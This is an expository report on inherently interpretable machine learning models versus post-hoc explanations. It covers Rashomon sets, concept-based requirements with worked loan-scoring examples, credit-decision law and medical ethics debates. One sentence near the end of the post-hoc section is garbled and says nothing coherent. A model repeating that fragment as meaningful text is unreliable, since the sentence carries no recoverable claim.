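# Machine learning systems built to show their reasoning and the structure of what they model

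## What it means for a model to show its reasons or the structure of its subject

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes a description of a case, such as a loan application, an X-ray or a passage of text, and returns an output, such as a probability of default, a diagnosis or the next word. An *inherently interpretable model* is one whose computation, or a stated part of it, has a form that its intended reader can follow. A table that adds points for a steady job and subtracts them for a missed payment is a simple example. An *opaque model*, or black box, is one whose computation is too complicated for a person to follow, or whose owner keeps it secret. Large neural networks are usually opaque because they are so complicated.

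People usually want a readable model for one of two purposes, and ordinary training isn't designed to serve either. Some need to know why the model gave a particular output, because a judge, a doctor or a rejected loan applicant will ask. Others want to learn how the subject itself works, and hope the model has picked this up from the data.

### Training for accuracy

Training starts from cases whose answers are already known. A lender might have 50,000 old loans, each with the applicant's details $x$ and a record $y$ of whether the borrower defaulted. The model is a function $f$ with adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. A scoring formula may have ten of them and a neural network billions. A *loss function* $L$ puts a size on each mistake, for example the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. Training then looks for the parameters that make the average loss small:

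$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

For a neural network, the computer works out how the average loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. A flexible enough model could memorise the old loans, so developers hold some loans back from training and judge the model by its loss on those.

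The formula only compares outputs with answers, so it does not depend on how the model gets from $x$ to $f(x)$. Two models with identical outputs have identical losses, even if one can be written in four lines and the other requires a million multiplications, and training favors the second if it is even very slightly more accurate. A designer who wants a readable model has to restrict the functions that training may choose from or add a penalty for complexity to the loss. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes interpretable models in much the same way, as models whose form is constrained so that they are useful to someone or fit something known about the field, such as that a certain risk can only rise with a certain measurement.

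### Reasons and structure

In this report, a model's *reasons* are the account of why it gave an output, and *structure* is what the model has learned about how its subject works. A system can show either without the other.

A model can show all its reasons but little of the structure of its subject. Suppose a bank decides on loans with a table that subtracts points for each recent credit application, for each change of address in the last five years, and for a bank account less than two years old. A refused applicant can check every step of the calculation, but the table may not show why borrowers default. Moving house does not in itself stop people from repaying. People who move often may be more likely to have insecure work, which the bank has not measured.

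Suppose the bank's research department trains 500 decision trees that vote on each case, then varies the inputs to see how the combined prediction changes. The department finds that defaults rise steeply once repayments exceed a third of income, and new records show the same pattern. The bank has learned something about borrowers, even though nobody can trace how the model reached its prediction for any single applicant.

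A model can be perfectly readable and have no causal meaning, and real examples are common. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points to models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. They rely on past crimes, which predict future ones without causing them.

The two purposes can call for different answers about the same model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team, here the features of an input. A feature's credit is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. This calculation requires an assumption about the features that are still unknown. The "interventional" version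 ignores any links between the known and unknown features and lets the unknown ones vary as they do in the whole population. The "observational" version uses those links, so the known features help in guessing the unknown ones.

The interventional and observational versions can give very different credit to the same feature. Suppose the model's output is the applicant's debt score, and debt and number of open accounts follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. An applicant scores 1 on both. The interventional version credits debt with 1 and accounts with 0. In the observational version, learning the number of accounts first raises the expected debt score from 0 to 0.8, while learning it after debt adds nothing, so accounts get the average of the two, 0.4, and debt gets the remaining 0.6. Because the model does not use the number of accounts,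 an applicant who closes a few in response to that 0.4 will not change the decision. The 0.4 is still informative to someone studying borrowers, since accounts and debt are correlated.

Chen and colleagues tested both situations. On data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, they trained a model to predict default and then reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with those ranked most important. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from the interventional version than when it came from the observational one. They then took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. This time the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The loan experiment measured changes in the model's predictions rather than in anyone's ability to repay, and the drug response was simulated so that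 the right answer would be known. These limitations hardly affect the conclusion that which features count as important depends on whether the question is about the model or about the world.

### Predictive and explanatory modelling

Statisticians were arguing over a closely related distinction well before the term "explainable AI" existed. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, names two goals in analysing data: to predict the responses to future inputs, and to learn how nature connects inputs to responses. He divides statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume a formula for how nature produced the data, often a linear regression, then estimate its coefficients and draw conclusions from them. Algorithmic modellers treat nature's mechanism as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and test it on new cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians were data modellers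 and thought their approach was mostly wrong. Their conclusions describe the fitted formula, and may be false of nature if the formula imitates it poorly.

Breiman's best example concerns 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements on each. Predicting survival for everybody gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, reduced this to 17.4%, and a random forest, which takes a majority vote across many decision trees, reduced it to 12.3%. The regression's coefficients suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, higher than predicting survival for everybody. Breiman then scrambled the values of each variable in turn and counted the forest's extra mistakes. Scrambling variable 12 or 17 caused the largest increases, and a forest with either one alone had an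 error rate of 14.3%.

The opaque model therefore gave a better picture of the disease than the readable one. This is only one small dataset, and the forest showed which measurements carry information about death, not what causes it. Variables 12 and 17 are so highly correlated that either can stand in for the other. Still, the example refutes the idea that people can learn about a subject only from models they can read. Breiman also believed that accurate models generally have to be complicated. Rudin disputes this for noisy data, partly based on the Rashomon set, the collection of all models in a given class that perform nearly as well as the best one.

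In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) uses "explain" to mean testing a causal theory, which is narrower than what Breiman means by "information". For example, a researcher might theorize that trust makes people willing to buy online. Nobody can measure trust directly, so the researcher fits a model to questionnaire answers and hopes the model matches the theory. Predictive work does not need a causal theory and can use any function of the available data that forecasts well.

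Several differences follow. An explanatory model has to represent causes, where a predictive one can live off associations. Theory dictates the form of an explanatory model, while a predictive modeller can let the data choose. Timing matters too: today's oil price may help to explain today's air fares, but it is no use for a forecast that somebody had to make last month. The remaining difference is about error. For a new case $x$, Shmueli splits the expected squared error of a fitted model $\hat f$ into three parts:

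$$\text{expected error} = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \text{Bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)$$

$\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is noise that no model can remove. Bias comes from giving the model the wrong form, and the last term comes from estimating the model from a limited sample. Explanatory modellers concentrate on removing bias. Predictive modellers want the smallest total, and will accept some bias if doing so reduces variance by more.

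A wrong model can predict better than the right one. Suppose two uncorrelated causes, each with variance 1, affect $Y$, the second with a true coefficient of only 0.05. Suppose also that the noise has variance 1 and there are 100 observations. When the second cause has the value 1, estimating its coefficient adds roughly 1/100 = 0.01 to the expected squared error. Leaving it out adds a squared bias of only 0.05² = 0.0025, so the model without the second cause predicts better.

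The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings that ended in 2009, is a similar case. Shmueli recounts that a leading team found that details such as actors and directors did not improve the accuracy of a well-tuned system, but that knowing which films a person had rated, whatever the ratings, did. Yet a theory of people's taste in films would seem incomplete if it left out the actors.

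Neural networks present a further obstacle, which *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with school grades from Portugal. A linear model predicts a pupil's mathematics grade, out of 20, as 10.46 plus 0.77 for each point by which the pupil's Portuguese grade exceeds the average. Both numbers mean something about pupils. A neural network that uses all the recorded attributes reduces the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, though this isn't a fair measure of how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model, because the linear model used only one attribute. But a large weight inside the network may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights, and it corresponds to nothing about pupils that anyone could name.

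Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that scientists should examine the network as a whole. For instance, scientists can calculate the average grade it predicts for pupils with a given Portuguese grade, with other attributes varying as they do among those pupils. Such results describe associations, and inferring causes from them requires further assumptions. Freiesleben and colleagues also object that interpretability research often conflates auditing a model with learning about the world, which again confuses the model's reasons with the structure of its subject.

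### Built-in interpretability and post-hoc explanation

A designer who wants a model to show its reasons can constrain it before training, so that the reader sees the computation itself. Alternatively, the designer can train an opaque model for accuracy and then use a separate method to produce a *post-hoc explanation*. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the opaque model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. A saliency map, another post-hoc explanation, highlights the pixels that most influenced an image classifier's output. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that such methods are attractive because they work on any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy.

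Rudin makes the best-known case against explanations of opaque models. By an "explanation" Rudin means a second, readable model that is supposed to reproduce most of the first model's behaviour. If the two agreed on every input, the readable model could simply replace the opaque one. If they don't always agree, the explanation is sometimes wrong. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the people affected cannot tell who they are.

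An explanation that matches a model's outputs may still have low *faithfulness*, the degree to which it describes the computation that actually took place. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to account for them, and accused the tool of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, and a tool that used only those could produce the same pattern. ProPublica's model therefore could not establish what COMPAS computed, whether or not the tool was fair. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that when an output looks odd, it can be hard to tell whether the opaque model has gone wrong or only its explanation.

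The argument about perfect agreement is sound for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but it does not show that every statement about an opaque model must be false. "This model never reads the applicant's postcode" can be exactly true without replacing the model. A different objection applies to partial truths, which may explain too little. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the saliency map supporting "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one supporting "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly mark the important pixels, but a reader still cannot tell why the classifier preferred one label.

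Defenders reply that an approximation can be useful without being faithful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that we rely on human experts even though their explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements. They cite an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the opaque system alone, and another in which explanations helped people predict how a model would respond to changed inputs. They also acknowledge that some studies found that explanations made users over-reliant, or made the human and the machine together perform worse than with no explanation, and that one found that saliency methods gave reassuring pictures even for untrained networks.

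They also make a concession that seems to me-free readers of a loan refusal the important one.

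## Setting the requirement: what must be shown, to whom, and by what test

A rejected loan applicant, a loan officer and a bank's auditor may all ask for an interpretable model but want different things from it. The applicant wants the reasons for one decision. The officer has dozens of cases to check in a day, while the auditor may spend a month looking for a kind of discrimination that nobody thought of when the bank trained the model. A builder therefore has to replace "interpretable" with a claim that a test could disprove. For example, the claim might be that a loan officer with the scoring table and an applicant's record can correctly work out the score within two minutes in 95 cases out of 100.

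### Kinds of transparency

Researchers have often called models interpretable without saying what they meant, as Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton separated three properties that the word had covered. A model is *simulatable* if a person, given the input and the parameters, can in reasonable time work through every calculation that leads to the output. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. *Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove, for instance, that fitting a linear model will reach a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

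Simulatability depends on a model's size more than its type. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a very large one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A large decision tree can still take little work to use on a single case. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on each path can have 1,024 endpoints, but each applicant answers only ten questions. The applicant can follow that path easily, while the auditor has to deal with the whole tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's three headings, limits the depth of its trees for this reason.

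A decomposable model can also mislead readers, because a plain label on a weight doesn't guarantee that they will draw the right conclusion from it. Lipton points out that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight labelled "vaccinated" can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

### The reader and the task

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that the need for an explanation arises when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Machines sort letters by postcode and help aircraft avoid collisions without giving explanations, either because mistakes do little harm or because engineers have studied the problem so thoroughly that people trust the results. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty, which can be quantified, as when engineers calculate the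 likely error in an estimate of a missile's position. A bank, for example, cannot calculate the harm from a bias that it never thought to measure, but an explanation gives somebody a chance to notice the bias.

The right explanation then depends on what is missing and who will use the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a search for bias, like scientific work, calls for the general patterns in a model rather than the reasons for one case. A doctor at a bedside has little time and may need an explanation that is quick to understand. Experts may prefer a larger model that uses ideas they already know to a smaller one that doesn't. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer these suggestions as hypotheses for experiments to test.

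Requirements in physics range from lenient to strict, depending on how a model is used. According to Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, a physicist can use a black box to imitate a slow simulation if it reproduces the simulation's results and the physicist knows where it stops being reliable. A physicist who announces a discovery has to show how the model works and connect it with existing knowledge.

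Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe three levels of testing. In *application-grounded* evaluation, the most realistic, the intended users do their actual job with the model, as when doctors use it to make diagnoses. In *human-grounded* evaluation, people do a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people and measures a stand-in for understanding, such as the number of rules. Rules are easy to count, but the count is good evidence only if earlier experiments have shown that people understand models with fewer rules better. Builders also can't use it to determine whether five rules are easier to follow than five stored examples.

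### Agreed concepts and manageable combinations

Even with these distinctions, the builder has to invent a test. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model is interpretable to a user if, after a translation between the model's terms and the user's, both reach the same result from the same input. Nobody can check this for every input, since even an image of 100 black-or-white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $10^{30}$. But if the output depends only on ten yes-or-no concepts, there are only 1,024 combinations to check.

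*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a fuller set of requirements. It assumes a reader who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts and can do only a limited amount of calculation.

They begin with the meaning of the concepts, on which the model and the reader must agree. Let $c_w^h(z)$ be how strongly the reader thinks concept $w$ applies to case $z$, and $c_w(z)$ the model's own value. For any two cases $z$ and $z'$,

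$$c_w^h(z) < c_w^h(z') \;\Rightarrow\; c_w(z) < c_w(z')$$

If the reader thinks one apple is bigger than another, the model must also rank it as bigger. The size of the difference does not matter, because the units are arbitrary.

The model must also give the same output for any two cases with the same concept values. Barbiero and colleagues measure violations with gradients, which list how fast a quantity changes as each input changes. Suppose the only shared concept is missed payments, $x_1$, but the model computes $2x_1 + x_2$, where $x_2$ depends on the applicant's postcode. The concept's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the output's is $(2, 1)$. The violation is the share of the output gradient's squared length that lies outside the concept's direction, here $1^2/(2^2+1^2) = 0.2$. It would be 0 if the model did not use $x_2$.

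Finally, the model must combine the concepts in a way the reader can follow. Barbiero and colleagues define a suitable family of functions by naming an operation that leaves every member of the family unchanged. For linear functions of a concept $c$, the operation is to average the values at equal distances on either side:

$$f(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(c+\delta) + f(c-\delta)\big)$$

Any linear function passes the averaging test, while $c^2$ becomes $c^2 + \delta^2$ and fails. The builder has to choose a family of functions that suits the reader, and linearity is rarely enough. A linear formula with a thousand concepts passes the test even though nobody could follow the sum, so the builder must also limit the number of concepts.

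In the controlled experiments of Barbiero and colleagues, adding a penalty to the loss for violating the requirements enforced them only approximately, and only on data like the training data. Building the requirements into the model's structure made them hold everywhere. Yet none of the many existing methods they compare guarantees agreed meanings through the model's structure. Designers instead assume that the meanings match, train the model on human labels, or repair the concepts afterwards.

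The test for agreed meanings also has a gap, because it constrains only pairs of cases that the reader ranks differently. Suppose the reader records only whether an applicant has ever missed a payment. A model could give values from 0.6 to 1 to everyone who has, and from 0 to 0.4 to everyone who hasn't, then vary the value within each range to encode the applicant's neighbourhood. It would never rank anyone in the wrong order, and its output could be a simple linear function of this concept alone. The model would then satisfy all the requirements even though a concept named "missed payments" carried information about where people live.

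### Five conditions and a toy classifier

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from the American company Guide Labs, sets a requirement that explicitly covers such leakage. It was written for Steerling-8B, a language model whose predictions pass partly through named concepts, but it also applies to simpler models. The paper treats a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a "card" that describes the variable to people. The builder states in advance which interventions the explanation should cover, how large an error $\xi$ is tolerable, and what fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction the concepts must account for. The guarantee then covers only what the builder specified, not every part of the model's workings.

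Consider a lender's classifier that reads bank statements and computes two concepts, each between 0 and 1: "missed payments", $z_1$, and "steady income", $z_2$. A residual $r$ contains everything else. The classifier refuses the loan if the score $\ell$ is above zero:

$$\ell = 2z_1 - 1.5z_2 + r$$

One applicant has $z_1 = 0.9$, $z_2 = 0.8$ and $r = 0.1$. Missed payments contribute 1.8, steady income contributes −1.2 and the residual contributes 0.1, so the score is 0.7 and the lender refuses the loan. Suppose the lender has chosen $\xi = 0.05$ and $\zeta = 0.9$.

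*Nativeness* means that the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. The classifier passes this test because both concepts are in its formula. A separate detector that finds signs of missed payments inside an opaque network would fail, because the network can contain that information without using it to produce the output.

*Agreement* means that the explanation correctly predicts what an intervention will do. If $\hat\Delta\ell$ is the predicted change in the score and $\Delta\ell$ the change seen when somebody runs the altered model, then

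$$|\Delta\ell - \hat\Delta\ell| \le \xi$$

If the lender lowers $z_1$ from 0.9 to 0.2, the explanation predicts a change of $2 \times (-0.7) = -1.4$. The altered model gives $0.4 - 1.2 + 0.1 = -0.7$, which is exactly 1.4 below the original score. An explanation based on slopes would be wrong by 0.49 if the formula contained $z_1^2$ instead of $2z_1$. The slope at 0.9 would be 1.8, so the predicted change would be −1.26, but the real change would be −0.77.

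*Validity* requires interventions of a kind the model was trained to handle. Since $z_1$ ranged from 0 to 1 in training, setting it to 0.2 is acceptable and setting it to 5 is not. The same condition applies to deleting a word from a text to see whether the word mattered. Unless the training data included texts with blanks, any change in the model's output may be due only to the blank being unfamiliar.

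*Interpretation* means that the card accurately describes the variable. Suppose staff rate the payment records of 200 applicants, and their ratings are within 0.05 of $z_1$ for 194 of them. Suppose they also find that applicants with equally good records get the same $z_1$ wherever they live. The lender can then reasonably accept the card, though it must decide for itself how much evidence is enough.

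*Coverage* requires the concepts to account for at least the fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the builder to report the residual. One way to calculate the fraction is to add the absolute values of the concepts' contributions and divide by the same sum with the residual included. This gives $(1.8 + 1.2)/(1.8 + 1.2 + 0.1)$, or 97%, so the classifier passes. If the contributions were 0.2 and −0.1 and the residual 0.6, the score would still be 0.7, but coverage would be 33%.

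A leaky classifier might use the same formula but add 0.4 to $z_1$ for anyone from one particular district. An applicant from that district whose record deserves 0.5 gets 0.9. With the same income and residual as before, the score is again 0.7 and the lender refuses the loan. The results for nativeness, agreement, validity and coverage are the same as for the clean classifier. Interpretation fails because the card labels the variable "missed payments" when it also encodes the applicant's address. If the same applicant lived elsewhere, the score would be $1.0 - 1.2 + 0.1 = -0.1$, and the lender would approve the loan. A lender that checked only the numbers would blame the refusal on missed payments. Madsen and colleagues give a similar example, a "sports" concept that also encodes gender.

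The clean classifier passes the Guide Labs conditions but would fail those of Barbiero and colleagues if $r$ differed between applicants with the same concept values. The stricter rule matters in close cases. An applicant with $z_1 = 0.7$, $z_2 = 0.96$ and $r = 0.1$ scores 0.06 and is refused, with coverage of 97%. Without the residual, the score would be −0.04 and the lender would approve, so the residual decides the case even though the concepts account for nearly all of the calculation. A lender that must give reasons should therefore also require that the residual never decides a case, or have a person review the cases where it does.

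### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people who face certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

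American law is narrower and more concrete. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons, and telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, although the lender need not explain why a factor counted against the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but this did not remove the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and the regulation.

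Neither legal system requires an inherently interpretable model. A lender can comply with an opaque model if it can establish which factors mattered. Using an interpretable model doesn't guarantee compliance, since a lender can still break EU law by sending the customer a page of algebra. Both systems require a true account of how the decision was made, so an explanation with low faithfulness is a legal problem as well as a technical one. The leaky classifier's notice about missed payments would be inaccurate, even though every number in it came directly from the model. In 2016, when the EU rules were new, Lipton noted that nobody had settled how to prove that an explanation was correct and not merely reassuring. Lipton thought a useful explanation would have to make claims that people can show to be false, and give them a way to change the decision if they do.

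### The case against requiring interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks developers should not treat interpretability as a requirement. According to Andrea Pederferri's summary of her paper "Against Interpretability" in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Krishnan argues that the concept is unclear and hard to put into practice, and that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness or privacy. She thinks developers should pursue those goals directly, using whatever tools work.

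The formal proposals of 2026 partly answer the charge of unclarity. The argument about means and ends is harder to dismiss, and for some goals it is right. A bank that wants equal error rates for men and women can measure them directly, and a readable model is neither necessary nor sufficient. Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about incompleteness limits the argument, because a bank cannot directly pursue a goal it has not stated. The argument also does not cover people who have a right to reasons even if those reasons serve no other purpose.

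Alex John London, a philosopher who writes on medical ethics, raises a different objection. As *"Just" accuracy?* summarises his argument, medical knowledge is full of gaps, and doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works. Evidence that it works matters most. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing exactly how it acts. A persuasive theory can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. On this view, preferring a simpler model to a more accurate one puts patients at risk, and some writers have called this preference a "lethal prejudice".

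It is hard to dispute that a readable model needs testing on new patients as much as an opaque one does, and that a plausible explanation is no substitute for that testing. But the comparison with lithium is limited, because a psychiatrist who cannot say how the drug works can still say that this patient should take it because it helped people with the same diagnosis in trials. With an opaque model, the doctor may not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. London makes a better comparison with doctors' own judgements about how age or other illnesses should change a treatment, which they often cannot fully explain either.

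Several replies start from what doctors owe patients. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who cannot explain their decisions give less respectful care, even when the system is reliable. Chan would allow black boxes for patients in desperate situations, or where the doctor can independently confirm the output, as a writer does with a spellchecker. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue on more practical grounds that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that an accurate system has no benefit if doctors refuse to use it.

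Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that patients need a justification even when the system is reliable. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live until her granddaughter's birth in six months. A black box designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that combines the length and quality of life, recommends palliative care over chemotherapy. It may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause Alice severe suffering, or that it would not keep her alive until the birth. Either reason might persuade Alice, but neither she nor her doctor knows whether the model relied on one of them.

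Muralidharan and colleagues do not think transparency would solve the problem, because a complete account of how the model weighed its inputs would still not connect the recommendation with what Alice cares about. They therefore want systems that represent values explicitly, so that doctor and patient can discuss them. Their argument counts against the black box, but it also means a model could satisfy all five Guide Labs conditions and still not give Alice what she needs. A builder working for patients like her would have to add a requirement about values.

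Reasons are most needed where people are likely to dispute the decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses doctors who want to withdraw treatment over a family's objections. Such disputes often arise because nobody has made clear whether the doctors think the treatment cannot work or the hospital is rationing it. An opaque prediction makes the dispute harder to settle, though the paper allows that better accuracy might compensate. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

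If a doctor can check the output, good evidence that the system is accurate may be enough. If the output decides what happens to someone who can contest it, the builder should require the system to give reasons, and should test whether they are true. London's warning about patients' lives applies in full only if the readable model is less accurate than the opaque one, which the builder can measure.

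## Estimating what a readable model costs in accuracy

The accuracy lost by using a readable model is the gap between the best opaque model and the best readable one on cases left out of both models' training. A builder can usually train a good opaque model quickly, but finding a good readable one may take much longer. It therefore helps to know before starting the search whether an accurate readable model is likely to exist.

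### The Rashomon set

Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to seven levels of questions. Let $\hat L(f)$ be a model's average loss on the training data and $\hat f$ the model in the class with the smallest loss. For a margin $\theta$, the Rashomon set is

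$$\hat R(\mathcal{F},\theta) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta\}$$

If the best tree misclassifies 25% of loans and $\theta$ is 0.02, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 27%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the whole class that falls inside the set.

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) locates the conflict between accuracy and interpretability in cases where no interpretable model belongs to the set of accurate ones.

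The answer then depends partly on the margin $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.05$, a readable model could make 500 extra mistakes in 10,000 cases and still count as near-best, which a lender might find unacceptable.

### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) argue in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. They consider a complex class $\mathcal{F}_2$ and a simple class $\mathcal{F}_1$ inside it. For example, $\mathcal{F}_2$ might contain all linear formulas, and $\mathcal{F}_1$ only those with a few whole-number coefficients.

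They first imagine that the simple class $\mathcal{F}_1$ is a random sample from the complex class $\mathcal{F}_2$. If a share $r$ of the complex class is near-best, the chance that none of $m$ simple models is near-best is about $(1-r)^m$. With $r$ at 1% and 526 simple models, this chance is 0.5%. With $r$ at 0.1%, it takes 5,156 simple models to get the same assurance. Training on a small class is also less likely to find a model that fits the old data by luck, so the best model in the class should do about as well on new cases.

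Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class at random, and by their own measurements a random draw explains very little. They sampled seven-level decision trees on 38 datasets and considered a Rashomon ratio of around $10^{-37}$% large. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about $2 \times 10^{11}$ complete three-level trees. If these were drawn at random from the seven-level trees, the chance that even one was near-best would be less than one in $10^{27}$. Simple models do well far more often than that, so their success must depend on how they are spread through the complex class.

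The paper's more realistic argument assumes that every near-best complex model has a simple model close to it, with predictions that differ by at most $\delta$ on average. It also assumes that the loss is smooth, so that changing the predictions raises the loss by at most $K$ times the size of the change. The simple model's loss is then at most $K\delta$ higher than the complex model's. Suppose the best opaque model has a loss of 0.300, $\theta$ is 0.02 and $K$ is 1. The Rashomon set then includes models with a loss of up to 0.320. A scoring table whose predictions are within 0.01 of the opaque model's has a loss of at most 0.310, so it belongs to the set. A larger $\theta$ leaves room for more approximations, including cruder ones.

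The argument fails if the simple class approximates the target poorly. For example, if borrowers default when they have exactly one of two characteristics, a model that adds points for each characteristic can get at most three of the four combinations right, even if many complex models get all four. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the general point that additive models lose performance when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features.

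Smoothness can also fail when the loss counts mistakes, because a tiny change in a score can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify on real data.

They suggest an easier check: training several different kinds of model to see whether they perform alike. They tried logistic regression, a single decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine (which separates classes with a curved boundary) and gradient-boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it). Wherever the Rashomon ratio was large, the five training accuracies were within about 5 percentage points of each other. But the methods sometimes also performed alike when the measured ratio was small, so similar performance is a reason to look for a readable model, not a guarantee of finding one. Even a loss of accuracy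 within those 5 points may matter.

### Why noisy outcomes help simple models

An outcome is noisy if cases with the same recorded features can turn out differently. Two borrowers may look identical on paper, but one later loses a job. A short calculation shows why this helps simple models. If chance flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability $\rho$, a model that was wrong at a rate $e$ becomes wrong at the rate

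$$e' = \rho + (1-2\rho)e$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, an error rate of 10% becomes 26% and 13% becomes 27.8%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 3 points to 1.8, so the worse model now falls within a margin of 2 points.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer route that includes the analyst's own choices. Noise first increases the variance of the loss, which for a count of mistakes is $e(1-e)$. In the example, the better model's variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Training results then become a less reliable guide to new cases. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, every model in the true Rashomon set, which uses expected loss on new cases instead of training loss, satisfies

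$$L(f) - \hat L(f) \le \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\varepsilon} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\varepsilon}}$$

Here $L(f)$ is the expected loss on new cases, $n$ is the number of training cases, $|R|$ is the number of models in the set, and $\sigma^2$ is their largest variance. With 1,000 training cases, 1,000 near-best models and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the limit on the gap from about 4.9 to 6.8 points.

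An analyst who sees a model do much worse on held-out data than on its training data will switch to a simpler class of models. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to real datasets, cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, selected shallower trees. Simpler classes also tend to have a larger share of models that are nearly as accurate as the best in the class, because each extra level of questions adds bad trees faster than good ones. Semenova and colleagues proved this for complete decision trees under certain assumptions, such as that every endpoint of a near-best tree is right clearly more often than wrong. Their calculations on 19 datasets showed the same pattern. When a simple class contains many good models, the analyst may find an even simpler one among them.

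They also tested the effect of noise directly by flipping up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, and the number of near-best four-level trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds.

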